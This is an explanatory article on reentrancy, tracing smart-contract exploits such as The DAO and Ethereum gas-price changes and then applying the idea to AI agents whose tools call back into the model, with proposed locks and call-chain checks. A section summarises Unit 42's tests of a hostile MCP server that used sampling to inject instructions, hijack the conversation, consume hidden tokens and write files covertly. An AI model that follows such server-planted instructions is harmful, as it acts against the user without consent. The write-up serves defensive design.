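A budget limit needs an exception for the same reason. If the harness blocks every call once the budget runs out, it also blocks the call that would cancel the hotel booking. It should block new bookings but let cancellations and status checks draw on the reserve.

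## How did smart contracts learn to prevent reentrancy?

When a program calls outside code, that code can call back while the program is still waiting. Programmers usually plan only for the call to succeed, fail or go unanswered. Smart contracts prevent theft through such callbacks mainly by updating their own records before calling other code, or by locking themselves until the call returns. For years, many contracts also relied on giving the called code too little gas to do any damage, but this became unreliable when Ethereum changed how much gas some operations require.

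### A withdrawal in the wrong order

The Solidity manual illustrates the bug with a contract called Fund, which holds ether for its members and records each member's share. The faulty version of its `withdraw` function sends the caller their whole share, then sets the recorded share to zero if the payment succeeded. This order seems sensible because a member whose payment fails keeps their recorded share.

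But a member can be a contract, and sending ether to a contract runs its code. Suppose Fund holds 4 ether, 1 belonging to a contract controlled by Mallory and 3 to other members. Mallory's contract calls `withdraw`, and its code for receiving ether calls `withdraw` again.

| What happens | Ether in Fund | Mallory's recorded share | Ether paid to Mallory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first call | 4 | 1 | 0 |
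| The first call sends 1 ether | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The second call, made during the first, sends 1 ether | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The third call, made during the second, sends 1 ether | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The fourth call, made during the third, sends 1 ether | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| All four calls finish, and each sets the share to zero | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Every call reads a share of 1, because none of the earlier calls has reached its second step. The other members' shares still add up to 3 ether, but Fund has no ether left to pay them. In a larger fund, the cycle could continue until the gas ran low. The gas limit caps the number of withdrawals in one transaction, but each withdrawal can bring in far more than its gas costs.

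The corrected version copies the share into a temporary variable, sets the recorded share to zero, and only then sends the money. If the payment fails, the function reverts.

| What happens | Ether in Fund | Mallory's recorded share | Ether paid to Mallory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first call | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The first call copies the share and sets the record to zero | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The first call sends 1 ether | 3 | 0 | 1 |
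| The second call, made during the first, finds a share of 0 and sends nothing | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Both calls finish | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Mallory can still call back, but gains nothing because the share is already set to zero. If the first payment fails, the revert restores the share. Without the revert, the early zero would be a false record like the one in the faulty relayer.

### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a contract on Ethereum. In the spring of 2016 it collected about 11.5 million ether from investors, who were to vote on how to spend it. In June an attacker used reentrancy to take ether worth around $50 million at the time. *Smart contract security* puts the amount at 3.6 million ether.

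An investor who disagreed with the others could leave by splitting off a new fund. The contract moved the investor's share of the ether into the new fund, sent the investor any rewards due, and only then cleared the investor's balance. The reward payment ran the attacker's code, which requested the same split again before the contract cleared the balance.

The rules of the new fund kept the attacker from withdrawing the ether for about four weeks, which gave the community time to argue about a response. No transaction had failed, so Ethereum's ordinary revert did not apply. On 20 July 2016 most of the network adopted a hard fork, a change of rules that computers must install to stay on the same chain. The fork moved The DAO's ether, including the stolen part, to a contract where investors could reclaim it.

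A minority objected that nobody should rewrite balances, and kept using the old rules. Their chain still exists as Ethereum Classic. The fork recovered the money, but it took weeks of public dispute and split the network, so contract authors couldn't count on another fork.

### Records first, outside calls last

The corrected `withdraw` function follows a rule called checks-effects-interactions, under which a function first checks that the request is valid, then updates the contract's own records, and calls other contracts last. The Solidity manual recommends always following this order, even when calling a contract the programmer knows, because that contract may call an unknown one.

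The rule needs no extra storage, but programmers have to recognise every outside call, and some are easy to miss. *Insufficient Gas Griefing*, a page that catalogues common contract flaws, gives the example of `_safeMint`, a function for creating digital collectibles in the widely used OpenZeppelin library. If the new owner is a contract, `_safeMint` calls it to check that it can handle collectibles, and this outside call runs the owner's code. A programmer who updates a record after calling `_safeMint` repeats the mistake in Fund.

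Some contracts can't make every update before calling another contract. For example, a contract that swaps one currency for another may not know how much to record until the exchange returns the money, so it needs another way to keep callers out while it waits.

### Locks

A reentrancy guard is a lock, usually a true-or-false value in the contract's storage. A guarded function checks that the lock is open, closes it, does its work and reopens it. If outside code calls the function again before it finishes, the lock is closed and the second call reverts. If the first call fails, the network undoes all of that call's changes, including closing the lock, so a failure can't leave the contract locked.

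The lock protects only functions that check it. *Insufficient Gas Griefing* describes cross-function reentrancy, in which an attacker uses a second function that shares the same records. Suppose a contract has a guarded `withdraw` function that pays before clearing the balance, and an unguarded `transfer` function that moves a balance to another user. Mallory withdraws her balance of 1 ether. During the payment, her code calls `transfer` to give the same balance to an accomplice. The `withdraw` function then sets Mallory's balance to zero, which it already is, and the accomplice withdraws another ether, so the contract has paid out the same deposit twice. Putting the same lock on both functions would prevent this.

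Cross-contract reentrancy is harder to prevent because each contract normally has its own lock. An exchange may use one contract to process orders and another to hold the money. If the first contract calls outside code partway through an order, that code can call the second contract, whose lock is still open. To prevent this, the two contracts would have to share a lock, or the second would have to check the first one's lock.

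In read-only reentrancy, an attacker can exploit the waiting contract without changing anything in it, because a different contract reads its out-of-date record. Suppose contract A holds deposits and contract B gives users one token for each ether they have in A. Both contracts guard their functions, but A pays before it updates its records. Mallory withdraws 1 ether from A, and during the payment Mallory's code claims a token from B. B still finds 1 ether in Mallory's balance in A, so it issues the token. A then sets the balance to zero, leaving Mallory with both the ether and the token.

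Neither lock stops this, because no call enters a guarded function twice. Contract A could prevent it by updating the balance before paying. B's author has fewer options, since A may belong to somebody else. If A makes the state of its lock public, B can check it and read the balance only when the lock is open.

### Letting recipients collect their money

The withdraw pattern, which keeps one failed refund from blocking an auction, also reduces the number of places where reentrancy can happen. An auction that sends refunds itself runs the bidders' code in the middle of its own work. If it only records what it owes, that code runs later, when the bidders collect their refunds. *Smart contract security* calls this "pull payments".

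But the function that makes the payment has to be safe. Fund already lets members collect their own money, but Mallory could still empty it.

The Solidity manual also suggests ways to limit the loss if these defences fail. A contract can cap the amount of ether it accepts, or compare its records with the ether it holds. In the faulty example, the comparison would show 0 ether held against 3 ether in recorded shares. The contract could then switch off most of its functions or hand control to a trusted party. The check uses gas, so a fund with thousands of members couldn't add up every share after each withdrawal.

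### Thefts since 2023

Attackers have continued to find reentrancy flaws long after the defences became standard advice. Each of these thefts got past a different one:

| Target | Date | Approximate loss | What the defence missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conic Finance | July 2023 | $3 million | A price it read from another contract was out of date |
| Pools on Curve, an exchange | July 2023 | $70 million | The compiler produced a faulty lock |
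| Penpie | September 2024 | $27 million | A function that collected rewards had no lock |
| GMX, an exchange | July 2025 | $42 million | The lock covered only one of the exchange's contracts |

Curve's programmers had used their locks correctly. The pools were written in Vyper, another contract language, and several functions were supposed to share one lock. But three versions of the Vyper compiler gave each function its own lock, so an attacker could enter one function while another was waiting for an outside call. The fault appeared only in the compiled program, so the source code looked safe to reviewers. People who had taken some of the money later returned much of it.

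Penpie's contract measured a reward by comparing its token balance before and after an outside call. During the call, the attacker's code made a deposit, which the contract counted as a reward. Checks-effects-interactions isn't enough for this kind of function, because the contract can't calculate the amount to record until the call has finished. A lock shared with the deposit function would have stopped the theft.

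At GMX, the contract that executed orders had a reentrancy guard, but the attacker's code called a different contract, the vault that held the exchange's money, while an order was still in progress. The attacker later returned most of the money for a reward of about $5 million.

### An allowance of 2,300 gas

After The DAO, many developers adopted a simpler protection than ordering or locks. A contract that sends ether with Solidity's `send` or `transfer` gives the recipient's code only 2,300 gas, known as the stipend. This is enough to write a log entry, but for years changing a stored value took at least 5,000 gas. So the recipient could call back into the sender but couldn't change any values stored there.

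The Solidity manual calls the flaw in the first version of its Fund example "not too serious" because that version uses `send`. The flaw becomes dangerous in the second version, which uses `call` and gives the recipient nearly all the remaining gas.

Developers came to treat the stipend as a security feature. In the forum thread *Core devs discussion about a vulnerability in Constantinople, delay of the upgrade*, one participant says that when auditors found a contract that made payments before updating its records, they would often note that the order was wrong but didn't matter, because `transfer` prevented reentrancy. The contract's author then had little reason to fix the order.

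### Constantinople

In August 2018, *EIP-1283* (Tang, 2018) proposed charging less gas when a transaction changes the same stored value more than once. Ethereum charged for every change as if each required a separate write to disk, although only the final value has to be written. Under the proposal, the first change would cost as much as before, but each later one would cost only 200 gas.

Reentrancy guards were among the features that would have benefited from the proposal, since they set and clear a lock in the same transaction. For a lock that starts at zero, the charge after refunds would have fallen from 10,000 gas to 400. But the proposal would also have removed another defence against reentrancy. Some storage writes would have needed only 200 gas, so a contract receiving Ether could have made them with the 2,300 gas that a simple transfer provides.

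Developers included the change in an upgrade called Constantinople. *Ethereum Constantinople Upgrade Announcement* (Jameson, 2019) gave 16 January 2019 as the expected date. On 15 January, the security firm ChainSecurity published *Constantinople enables new Reentrancy Attack* (2019), which showed a previously safe contract that the new prices would make vulnerable.

In the example, two people share a deposit and agree on a percentage for each. The contract sets the recorded deposit to zero, pays the first person, looks up the percentage again and pays the second. Suppose the deposit is 10 ether and the split gives everything to the first person. That person's code receives 10 ether and, before the second payment, changes the split to give everything to the second person. The contract then pays the second person another 10 ether, which belongs to other users.

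The contract's author had correctly cleared the deposit before paying anyone, but the second payment still depended on the recorded split, which could change between the two payments. Calculating both amounts before the first payment would have prevented the theft. Under the old gas prices, the mistake did no harm because the recipient's code didn't have enough gas to change the split.

ChainSecurity listed three conditions for such an attack. The contract had to make a payment and then take another step that mattered. An outsider had to be able to change a record that step depended on. The change also had to use less than 1,600 gas, the amount left from the stipend after the 700 charged for calling back.

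### The decision to postpone

Martin Holst Swende of the Ethereum Foundation brought the finding to the core developers' chat about 37 hours before the upgrade, calling the example "a bit contrived" and wondering whether the problem could arise in more common code. Danny Ryan asked whether developers often relied on the recipient having too little gas to write to storage. Dean Eigenmann replied that a significant number did.

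About three hours later, most of the developers on a video call favoured postponement. Nick Johnson argued that avoiding new bugs in contracts that had been secure should be one of their highest priorities. One forum user, who had long complained about people relying on the stipend for security, opposed the delay. Another answered that many developers had learned from documentation and articles that these payments were safe, and couldn't have known which behaviour not to trust.

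The Ethereum Foundation, Infura and several other organisations explained the decision in a joint statement. Researchers hadn't found a vulnerable contract in use, but they couldn't rule one out in the time left. According to The Next Web's *Ethereum devs reschedule Constantinople hard fork for late Feb* (2019), developers agreed later that week on a new date. They removed Tang's price cut from the upgrade.

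After the upgrade was postponed, ChainSecurity and its partners kept looking for contracts that matched the dangerous pattern and examined several hundred by hand. Most of the matches allowed reentrancy, but only the contract's owner or another privileged user could trigger it. One contract, which had copies at four addresses, was truly vulnerable. The immediate danger was small, although the researchers hadn't examined every contract or every possible form of the attack. Reaching that conclusion took much more work than they could have done in the day before the upgrade.

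### Writing the assumption into the rules

During the video call, Yoav Weiss had already suggested a fix that would still let writes use less gas. His suggestion became *EIP-2200* (Tang, 2019), which makes any attempt to write to storage fail if the call has 2,300 gas or less remaining. A repeated write might use only 800 gas under this proposal, but a recipient with just the stipend still can't make one, because the protection no longer depends on how much gas a write uses.

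Tang's proposal lists several alternatives that an earlier Ethereum Improvement Proposal had also considered. Raising the price of a repeated write above 2,300 gas would have lost much of the saving. Reducing the stipend would have made it almost useless. Developers could also have charged 5,000 gas for a repeated write and refunded 4,800, but callers would have had to supply more gas up front, and the rule that contracts relied on would have remained unstated. Another option was to apply the new prices only to contracts created after the upgrade.

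EIP-2200 was part of the Istanbul upgrade, scheduled for December 2019 (Jameson, 2019, *Ethereum Istanbul Upgrade Announcement*). EIP-2200 didn't protect developers who had chosen their own gas limits. ChainSecurity's *Istanbul Hardfork EIPs* (2019) warned that some contracts gave outside code 5,000 gas, assuming that wasn't enough to change storage. Under the new rules, that code could change storage if it had more than 2,300 gas left and was changing a value for the second time.

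### When reading became more expensive

Istanbul also included EIP-1884, which raised the cost of reading a stored value from 200 to 800 gas. Reads had become slower as Ethereum's records grew, and attackers can use operations that cost too little to mount denial-of-service attacks. The cost had already risen from 50 to 200 gas in October 2016.

This time the change affected the recipients of payments. Many contracts run a little code when they receive ether, and their authors had kept it within 2,300 gas. A single extra charge of 600 could push that code over the limit and make the payment fail. ChainSecurity gave the following examples:

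| Contract | Gas it received | Gas needed before | Gas needed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber, an exchange | 2,300 | 1,943 | 2,543 |
| Aragon, software for running organisations | 2,300 | 1,759 | 2,359 |
| Totle, a trading service, when it asked about the token REP | 5,000 | 4,511 | 6,311 |

Totle's case could have led to more than a failed payment. Totle called each currency's contract to get the number of decimal places, and it treated a failed call as zero because some currencies don't provide the figure. REP uses 18, so a failed call would have made Totle miscalculate quantities and might have let someone get around its minimum-price check. Both Aragon and Totle released fixes.

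Dedaub searched all deployed contracts and found more than 800 that were very likely to fail when they received a payment with only the stipend. A broader search found about 7,000 that might fail in some circumstances, though many of these were false alarms. Dedaub suggested halving the gas charge for log entries to compensate, since code that receives payments often writes one. In its tests, this cut the number of affected contracts roughly in half.

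Other callers could still pay some of these contracts by supplying more gas. But some developers had followed earlier advice to always use `transfer`. Their contracts couldn't supply more gas, so they could no longer pay certain recipients, and the developers often couldn't change the code. ChainSecurity reported that Consensys and others therefore reversed their advice. They now recommended sending money with `call`, which passes on nearly all the available gas, and using a separate guard against reentrancy.

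### Transient storage

Changing a lock in ordinary storage still used a fair amount of gas, particularly after a later upgrade limited refunds. In March 2024, Ethereum's Cancun upgrade added transient storage, which keeps a value only until the end of the transaction. Each read or write uses 100 gas, so a guard can check, close and reopen its lock with about 300 gas.

But the rule from EIP-2200 applies only to ordinary storage. Before the upgrade, ChainSecurity's *TSTORE Low Gas Reentrancy* (2023) pointed out that code with just the stipend could write to transient storage, so payments made with `transfer` would make reentrancy possible again.

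ChainSecurity's most realistic example is a contract that holds ether and lets an owner approve a withdrawal by someone else for one transaction. The contract keeps the approval in transient storage. When the other person withdraws, the contract checks the approval, sends the ether, and then reads the approval again to calculate how much to subtract from the owner's balance. If the two people collude, they can change a 10-ether approval to zero during the payment. The contract then subtracts nothing for the 10 ether it sent, so they can repeat the withdrawal until the contract is empty.

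Transient storage didn't make old contracts vulnerable by themselves, because none of them used it. The danger is in new contracts that use it, including those that make payments through old ones. ChainSecurity mentions Disperse, an older contract that sends ether to many people at once and that users had called more than 150,000 times. Disperse uses `transfer`, so a developer might assume that calling it can't lead to reentrancy. That assumption is now wrong for a contract that uses transient storage, even if the contract never makes a payment itself.

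The Solidity manual now tells developers not to rely on the stipend's limits, and its sample code notes that the compiler warns against `send` and `transfer`. But contracts already on the network still use them. In August 2026, the Ethereum Foundation listed the stipend among the reasons some contracts would stop working under Glamsterdam's new prices. Users can't fix this by raising the transaction's gas limit, because the recipient still gets only 2,300 gas.

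In 2019, developers rewrote the price cut to preserve what old contracts relied on. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) announced that they made no such change to Glamsterdam, so the contracts' owners have to adapt.

### Why a cost limit makes a fragile defence

The stipend prevented reentrancy only as long as 2,300 gas was too little for any operation that could change a record. This was not a rule of the network until EIP-2200. A programmer could test a contract thoroughly without noticing that its safety depended on this, because every test used the same gas costs.

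Prices also have to change, because they are supposed to match the work that computers do, and that work changes as the records grow and the software improves. A network that keeps its prices accurate therefore can't guarantee that a fixed amount of gas will always buy the same operations. After the Constantinople episode, ChainSecurity argued that Ethereum must avoid changes that affect how deployed contracts behave. By October 2019, it considered the higher price for reading reasonable, even though it had found contracts that the change would break.

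A reentrancy guard avoids this problem because it blocks the second entry no matter how much gas that entry uses. Ethereum also has a type of call, `STATICCALL`, that prevents the called code from changing anything. It can't send ether, but a contract that only needs information from another can use it instead of limiting the gas. EIP-2200 also improved on relying on gas costs, but it covered only one kind of storage, and the protection failed when Ethereum added another.

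An agent's budget would be just as fragile if it were used as a security barrier. Suppose an operator finds that an agent with a budget of $1 per task can't copy an entire customer database. If the model's price falls by half, or a new tool copies the database in one call, $1 may be enough. The operator should deny the agent permission to copy the database and base the budget on what the task is worth.

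## What happens when a tool calls back into the agent?

This is often harmless, as when a tool asks the model to summarise a document. It becomes dangerous when the model responds by calling a tool that is still running, because that tool's work may be half-finished and most agent software doesn't check which calls are open before starting another. The defences that contract programmers use help, but less than they do on Ethereum, because an agent's tools share files and notes that no single lock covers, and a model can make the same request in different words.

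### Four ways back in

Developers can wrap one agent as a tool for another. In an example from Microsoft, a user asks an assistant to book a flight to Paris and file the expense. The assistant calls a travel agent, which searches and books with its own tools and returns one line with the flight number and price. The assistant then calls a second agent to file the expense. Each inner agent receives only its request, and the assistant gets back only the final text. An inner agent can call back into the assistant if one of its tools leads there. The scanner that Hou and colleagues built treats an agent wrapped as a tool as a possible way back in, though it doesn't check for damaged records.

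A tool's own code may also call the model, as the formatting step does in Pan's example of tools A and B.

Hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at fixed points, are another route. In Claude Code, a "Stop hook" runs when the agent is about to finish and can send it back to work, for instance because some tests still fail. When the agent tries to stop again, the script runs again. The harness gives the script a flag, `stop_hook_active`, which is true if the agent is already continuing because of a Stop hook. Anthropic advises hook authors to check this flag so that the agent doesn't run indefinitely. The flag resembles a reentrancy guard, but it has no effect unless the script acts on it. According to Anthropic's guide, the harness also overrides a hook that has blocked the agent from stopping eight times in a row without progress, though a developer can raise that cap.

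The last route is sampling, a feature of the Model Context Protocol. Normally the client, which is the agent's side, calls a tool on a server. With sampling, the server sends the client a prompt while it is handling a tool call, and the client runs the prompt on its own model and returns the reply. The server needs no account with a model provider, because the client's owner pays for the model use. A later extension of the protocol let servers attach tools to these requests, so a server could run a whole agent loop using the client's tokens.

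| Route | What starts the extra model call | Is an earlier tool call still open? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wrapped as a tool | The outer agent's model | Yes |
| Tool that uses the model | The tool's code | Yes |
| Stop hook | A script that runs as the agent finishes | No |
| MCP sampling until July 2026 | The tool server, during a call | Yes |
| MCP sampling since July 2026 | The tool server, by ending the call with a question | No |

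A Stop hook can cause an endless loop, but this isn't strictly reentrancy, because the script returns before the agent continues.

### What a second call can find half finished

A smart contract keeps its unfinished work in storage, while an agent's is more scattered, with some of it in the conversation. The Model Context Protocol specification's *Sampling* page (2026) requires every tool request in a conversation to have a matching result before any other message follows. While tool A runs, the outer conversation therefore ends with an unanswered request. When A calls the model, the nested call usually gets a separate, shorter conversation. Unless that conversation includes the fact that A is already running, the model has no sign of it and may well choose A again.

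The rest of the unfinished work is outside the conversation. Pan's essay on tianpan.co mentions open transactions, partly written files and cursors, which mark a program's place in a long list. The agent's saved notes are another example.

| State | Half-finished condition | What a second call might do |
|---|---|---|
| Saved notes | The tool has read the old version and not yet saved the new one | Save a change that the first call then overwrites |
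| File | Half the lines are new | Read a mixture of old and new |
| Database transaction | Open, with some changes made | Commit the first call's incomplete changes |
| Cursor | At item 50 of 200 | Move to item 100, so that the first call skips 50 items |

None of these would produce an error message. The first call resumes and finishes normally, with wrong data.

### Pan's cycle, step by step

In Pan's example, two tools that each look harmless form a cycle:

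| Step | What happens | Calls still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model requests tool A | A |
| 2 | A calls the model | A → model |
| 3 | The model requests tool B | A → model → B |
| 4 | B calls the model to format its output | A → model → B → model |
| 5 | The model requests tool A | A → model → B → model → A |

The new call to A can repeat steps 2 to 5, and nothing returns until a limit stops the run.

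According to Pan, the display that engineers used to trace the run made the cycle hard to see. It listed nested calls one after another, as A, B, A, B, so the agent seemed to be switching back and forth between two tools. The list would look the same if each call had finished before the next began. An agent that keeps repeating finished calls may need clearer instructions or a turn limit, while a nested cycle needs a change in the tools. Pan recommends displays that draw the calls as a graph.

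The story is better read as an illustration than as a measurement. Pan says the run made its 25 tool calls in 400 milliseconds. That leaves 16 milliseconds for each call and the model reply that led to it, which is much faster than models usually answer.

This cycle is easy to prevent because a formatting step doesn't need tools. MCP's sampling rules include a setting that forbids the model from using any. A nested call with that setting can only return text, so step 5 can't happen. The setting is the closest thing an agent has to Ethereum's read-only `STATICCALL`. It doesn't work for a tool that needs the model to search or act on its behalf.

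### Recursion that does no harm

An agent may also call itself on purpose. To summarise a long report, it can start a sub-agent for each chapter, and a sub-agent with a very long chapter can start others for its sections. Pan considers this kind of recursion fine if it is bounded. Each sub-agent has its own conversation and a smaller task than its parent, and none depends on records that another has only half updated.

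Products differ in how many levels of sub-agents they allow. In Codex, a sub-agent can't start another by default, and OpenAI warns that raising this limit can turn broad instructions into repeated waves of delegation. Codex also caps open agent threads at six, which limits how many run at once but not the total. Claude Code has allowed five levels since June 2026, according to a changelog entry quoted by claudefa.st, a site with guides to the product. The open-source agent OpenClaw also allows five levels by default, and its *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives a default of five active children per agent. If no other limit applied, a full five-level tree would have 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 sub-agents, compared with 30 for two levels.

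Reentrancy can do damage even when it uses little compute. For example, a single sub-agent might edit a file that its parent is halfway through rewriting. Recursion can also be harmless and still use a lot of compute.

### Sampling on its way out

The final MCP specification of 28 July 2026 deprecates sampling. Existing software can still use it, but new software shouldn't adopt it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027 is the earliest that could remove sampling, though the maintainers may keep it longer.

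The reasons for retiring sampling were mostly practical. Van Gent (2026) noted in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* that few clients had supported it since its introduction in November 2024. A proper implementation needs approval screens, a way to choose models, security checks and support for tool loops. Van Gent also called sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features the proposal retired, because a server can use it to plant instructions in the model's input or extract private data.

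The recommended replacement is for servers to call a model provider directly, so the server's owner pays for the tokens. But the client can no longer detect, count or refuse the nested call, so a harness cannot keep a complete record of open calls.

The new version also changes how sampling works for software that still uses it. Previously, a server sent its request in the middle of a tool call and waited. Now it ends the call with a result that lists what it needs. The client gets the answers and calls the same tool again, with the same arguments and the answers attached. *Multi-round-trip requests*, from Model Context Protocol's documentation for Python developers, sums this up as "Return, don't call back". The Model Context Protocol (2026) release notice says the change is meant to let any copy of a server handle any request. The change also removes a source of reentrancy, much as the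 withdraw pattern does for contracts, because no tool call is open while the model works on the answer.

Körbächer (2026) explains in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* that, in the new design, the tool's code starts again from the top on every retry. Suppose a tool charges a customer's card and then asks the model to write a receipt. In the old design, the code paused after the charge and continued from there. If a developer moves the same code to the new design without reordering it, the first call charges the card and requests the receipt, and the second call charges the card again.

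To prevent this, the server can give the client a token that records how far the work has got, and the client returns it with the retry. A dishonest client could alter the token, for example to skip the confirmation before a deletion, so the specification requires servers to detect tampering wherever it could affect access or actions. The Python software encrypts the token, ties it to the tool and its arguments, and by default makes it expire after ten minutes. A client could still return a valid token twice, so Körbächer recommends that servers keep their own record of destructive operations and carry out each one at most once.

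A server could also keep answering with further questions forever, because the protocol doesn't limit the number of rounds. The Python client gives up after ten by default.

### Unit 42's tests of sampling

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what a hostile server could do with sampling. The researchers built a server that summarised code as advertised but also misused its access to the model, and connected it to a widely used coding assistant, which they don't name. They assumed that the assistant and its model worked properly and that only the server was hostile.

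| Category | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Resource theft | The model wrote about 1,000 extra words, and the assistant showed only the summary | The user paid for text they never saw |
| Conversation hijacking | The server's instructions became part of the conversation | The model followed them when the user asked further questions |
| Covert tool use | The model wrote a file to the user's computer while summarising | The user's files changed without clear consent |

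These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible in one product, but Unit 42 gives no success rates. The first result also depended on the assistant condensing the tool's output before displaying it, because the full output would have revealed the extra text.

A reentrancy guard wouldn't have stopped any of the three, because the server never entered the summarising tool a second time. The hijacked conversation does resemble ChainSecurity's example, in which one of two people sharing a deposit changed the agreed split after the first payment and before the second. In both cases, outside code changes something the caller later relies on.

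The resource theft depends more on who sets the limit. On Ethereum, a callback's gas counts against the limit that the paying user chose. In sampling, the server sets the maximum length of the reply and the client pays for it, so the client has to protect itself by refusing requests or limiting how many it accepts.

Unit 42 recommends several layers of defence. Before a request reaches the model, the client should separate the user's content from anything the server has added, remove suspicious patterns and cap tokens based on the type of task. It should then filter instruction-like text out of the model's reply and ask the user before running any tool. Clients should also keep the conversation history away from servers, restrict what each server may request and watch for unusually long or frequent requests. Unit 42 doesn't report how well these measures work.

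The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to review and deny each sampling request. To catch conversation hijacking and covert tool use, the person would have to review the replies as well as the prompts.

### Updating the records first

To see how the contract defences would work in an agent, suppose a shop's refund tool checks that order 17 has not been refunded, asks the model to write an apology, pays the customer $80 and then records the refund. While writing the apology, the model sees that the customer is unhappy and has no refund on record, so it calls the refund tool again. The second call also finds no refund. This time the model writes the apology without calling the tool, and the second call pays $80 and records the refund. The first call then resumes and pays another $80.

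Checks-effects-interactions prevents this. If the tool marks the order as "refund started" before it calls the model, the second call finds the mark and stops. The mark belongs to the order, so the wording of the model's request doesn't matter. This also works across tools if every tool that can pay a refund checks the same record.

A contract would undo the mark automatically if the call failed. An agent's tool can't rely on that, so a crash may leave the order marked as started but unpaid, and someone has to find out what happened.

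The tool could also call the model for the apology first, then check the order, mark it and pay, with no model call between these steps. Making an outside call first breaks the usual rule for contracts, but it is just as safe here because no outside code runs between the check and the mark.

Some tools can't record the outcome before calling the model. A tool that asks the model to rewrite the agent's saved notes doesn't have the new version until the model replies. It can only record that a rewrite is under way and reject other calls until the rewrite finishes, which amounts to a lock.

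### Locking tools that can't take a second call

Pan suggests that every tool's definition should state whether a second call is safe while the first is still open. For example, a second call is safe for summarising a text but not for starting a database transaction, and it is safe for reading a file unless the first call is still writing to that file. If the definition omits this label, the harness should assume that a second call is unsafe, so that the omission causes a visible error instead of silent damage. Pan reports no experiments on this or any of the essay's other proposals.

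The lock is more complicated for agents than for contracts because an agent's tools can run in parallel. If two unrelated calls need the same tool, the second should wait. But if the second call comes from inside the first, waiting causes a deadlock, because the first can't finish until the second returns and the second can't start until the first finishes. The harness therefore has to track where each call came from, so that it can delay unrelated calls and refuse nested ones.

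Operating systems often use a reentrant mutex, a lock that lets the thread holding it enter again and counts the entries. This avoids the deadlock, but it would also let the second refund through. It suits tools that can safely handle a second call before the first finishes, while other tools need a lock that rejects the second call.

Locking a tool also doesn't prevent the agent's form of cross-function reentrancy, in which the model changes the same data through another tool while the first is still running. Suppose the tool that rewrites the notes file is locked while it waits for the model, and the model adds a note to the file from the command line. The harness allows this because the command line is a different tool. When the first tool finishes, it overwrites the file with its own version, and the new note is lost.

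A sub-agent can also cause trouble without calling any locked tool if it reads half-updated notes and acts on them, as in read-only reentrancy. Locking the file instead of the tool would help in both cases, but only if every tool checked the lock, which is hard to ensure because a command-line tool can reach almost any file. If the sub-agent runs in a separate process, the lock also has to be stored where both processes can access it.

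### Checking which calls are open

Pan's main proposal is that the harness record which call started which. Before running a tool, it would search the chain of open calls for the same tool with the same arguments. In the cycle of A and B, the check at step 5 would find B and then the original call to A. If A's arguments were the same, the harness would refuse the call and report to the model that A was already running. The model could then try something else instead of using up its turns with no explanation. The check takes a handful of comparisons, which is trivial next to the computation in a model call.

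Unlike a harness, a contract can't inspect the whole chain of calls that led to it. It can compare its immediate caller with the account that signed the transaction and refuse to run if they differ. Lerner mentions this test as a way to guarantee that a contract starts at the same depth every time. The test is much cruder than inspecting the chain, because it also blocks every contract that has a legitimate reason to call.

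Deciding which calls count as the same is difficult. If the harness compares only the names of tools, it will block a research tool that calls itself on a narrower question. If it also compares arguments, a request to refund "order 17" won't match one to refund "the customer's latest order", even though both would result in the same payment. Pan calls the general problem hidden cycles, in which the agent uses different tools, arguments and documents but keeps returning to the same situation. To detect them, the harness would have to compare meanings, probably with another model that could be wrong. Pan believes the simple check would catch most cases in practice, but gives no figures.

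The check also ignores calls that have finished, so it wouldn't stop the web-search loop in bisheng, where each model call returns before the next one starts. Ignoring finished calls is an advantage for MCP's new retries. A retry has the same tool name and arguments as the original call, so a filter that blocked every repeat would break the protocol. The check allows the retry because the original call has finished.

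For any of this to work, each nested call has to carry a reference to its parent. If a tool uses its own connection to a model provider, as MCP now recommends for servers, the harness can detect only when the tool starts and returns. Such a server usually can't use the client's other tools, so it is less likely to cause a cycle through the harness, but it can still change a database that the client also uses.

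### Why a depth limit doesn't protect records

A depth limit blocks any call nested beyond a set level, however the model words it, so it doesn't need to recognise a cycle. In Pan's example, counting only tools, the first call to A is at depth 1, B is at depth 2 and the second call to A is at depth 3. A limit of 2 would block the second call to A, while a limit of 5 would allow a second and a third.

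Depth limits are useful mainly for preventing waste. The double refund needs only one extra call, so a limit that allows useful sub-agents may also allow the double refund. Ethereum's limit of 1,024 levels didn't stop the attack on The DAO either.

### One limit or two?

Ethereum's developers and Pan came to different conclusions about whether to limit depth separately. In 2016, Buterin proposed replacing the fixed limit on call depth with the 63/64 rule so that contracts would "only need to worry about the single limiting variable of gas", as quoted in Lerner's article on Bitslog. Lerner agrees with the principle but not the rule, and RSK still has both limits.

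Pan argues for separate limits on how many turns an agent can take and how deeply tools can call back into the model. One task might need thirty turns and a depth of three, while another might need three turns and a depth of ten. Pan also cites a complaint from users of DeepAgents, a library for building agents with sub-agents. Even when a parent agent had a limit of 50 super-steps, its sub-agents kept the default of 25 and crashed with errors that didn't show the real cause.

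The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because gas and turns measure different things. Nested calls all draw on the same supply of gas, so a gas limit also limits depth. Turn limits apply to each agent separately, so the number of turns allowed can multiply at each level of nesting. Suppose agents are nested three levels deep, each has a limit of ten turns, and every turn at the first two levels starts an inner agent. Together they can take 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 turns without any agent exceeding its limit. Per-agent turn limits therefore also need a depth limit. A token budget shared by all the agents would cap the total by itself.

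Even gas did not always account for the extra work that depth caused. Balance queries, for example, took more work at greater depth but used the same amount of gas. Lerner calculated that before EIP-150, a transaction with 8 million gas could have forced more than 300 million internal lookups. After EIP-150, the comparable figure was about 462,000. A single limit is enough only if it counts every resource that nesting uses.

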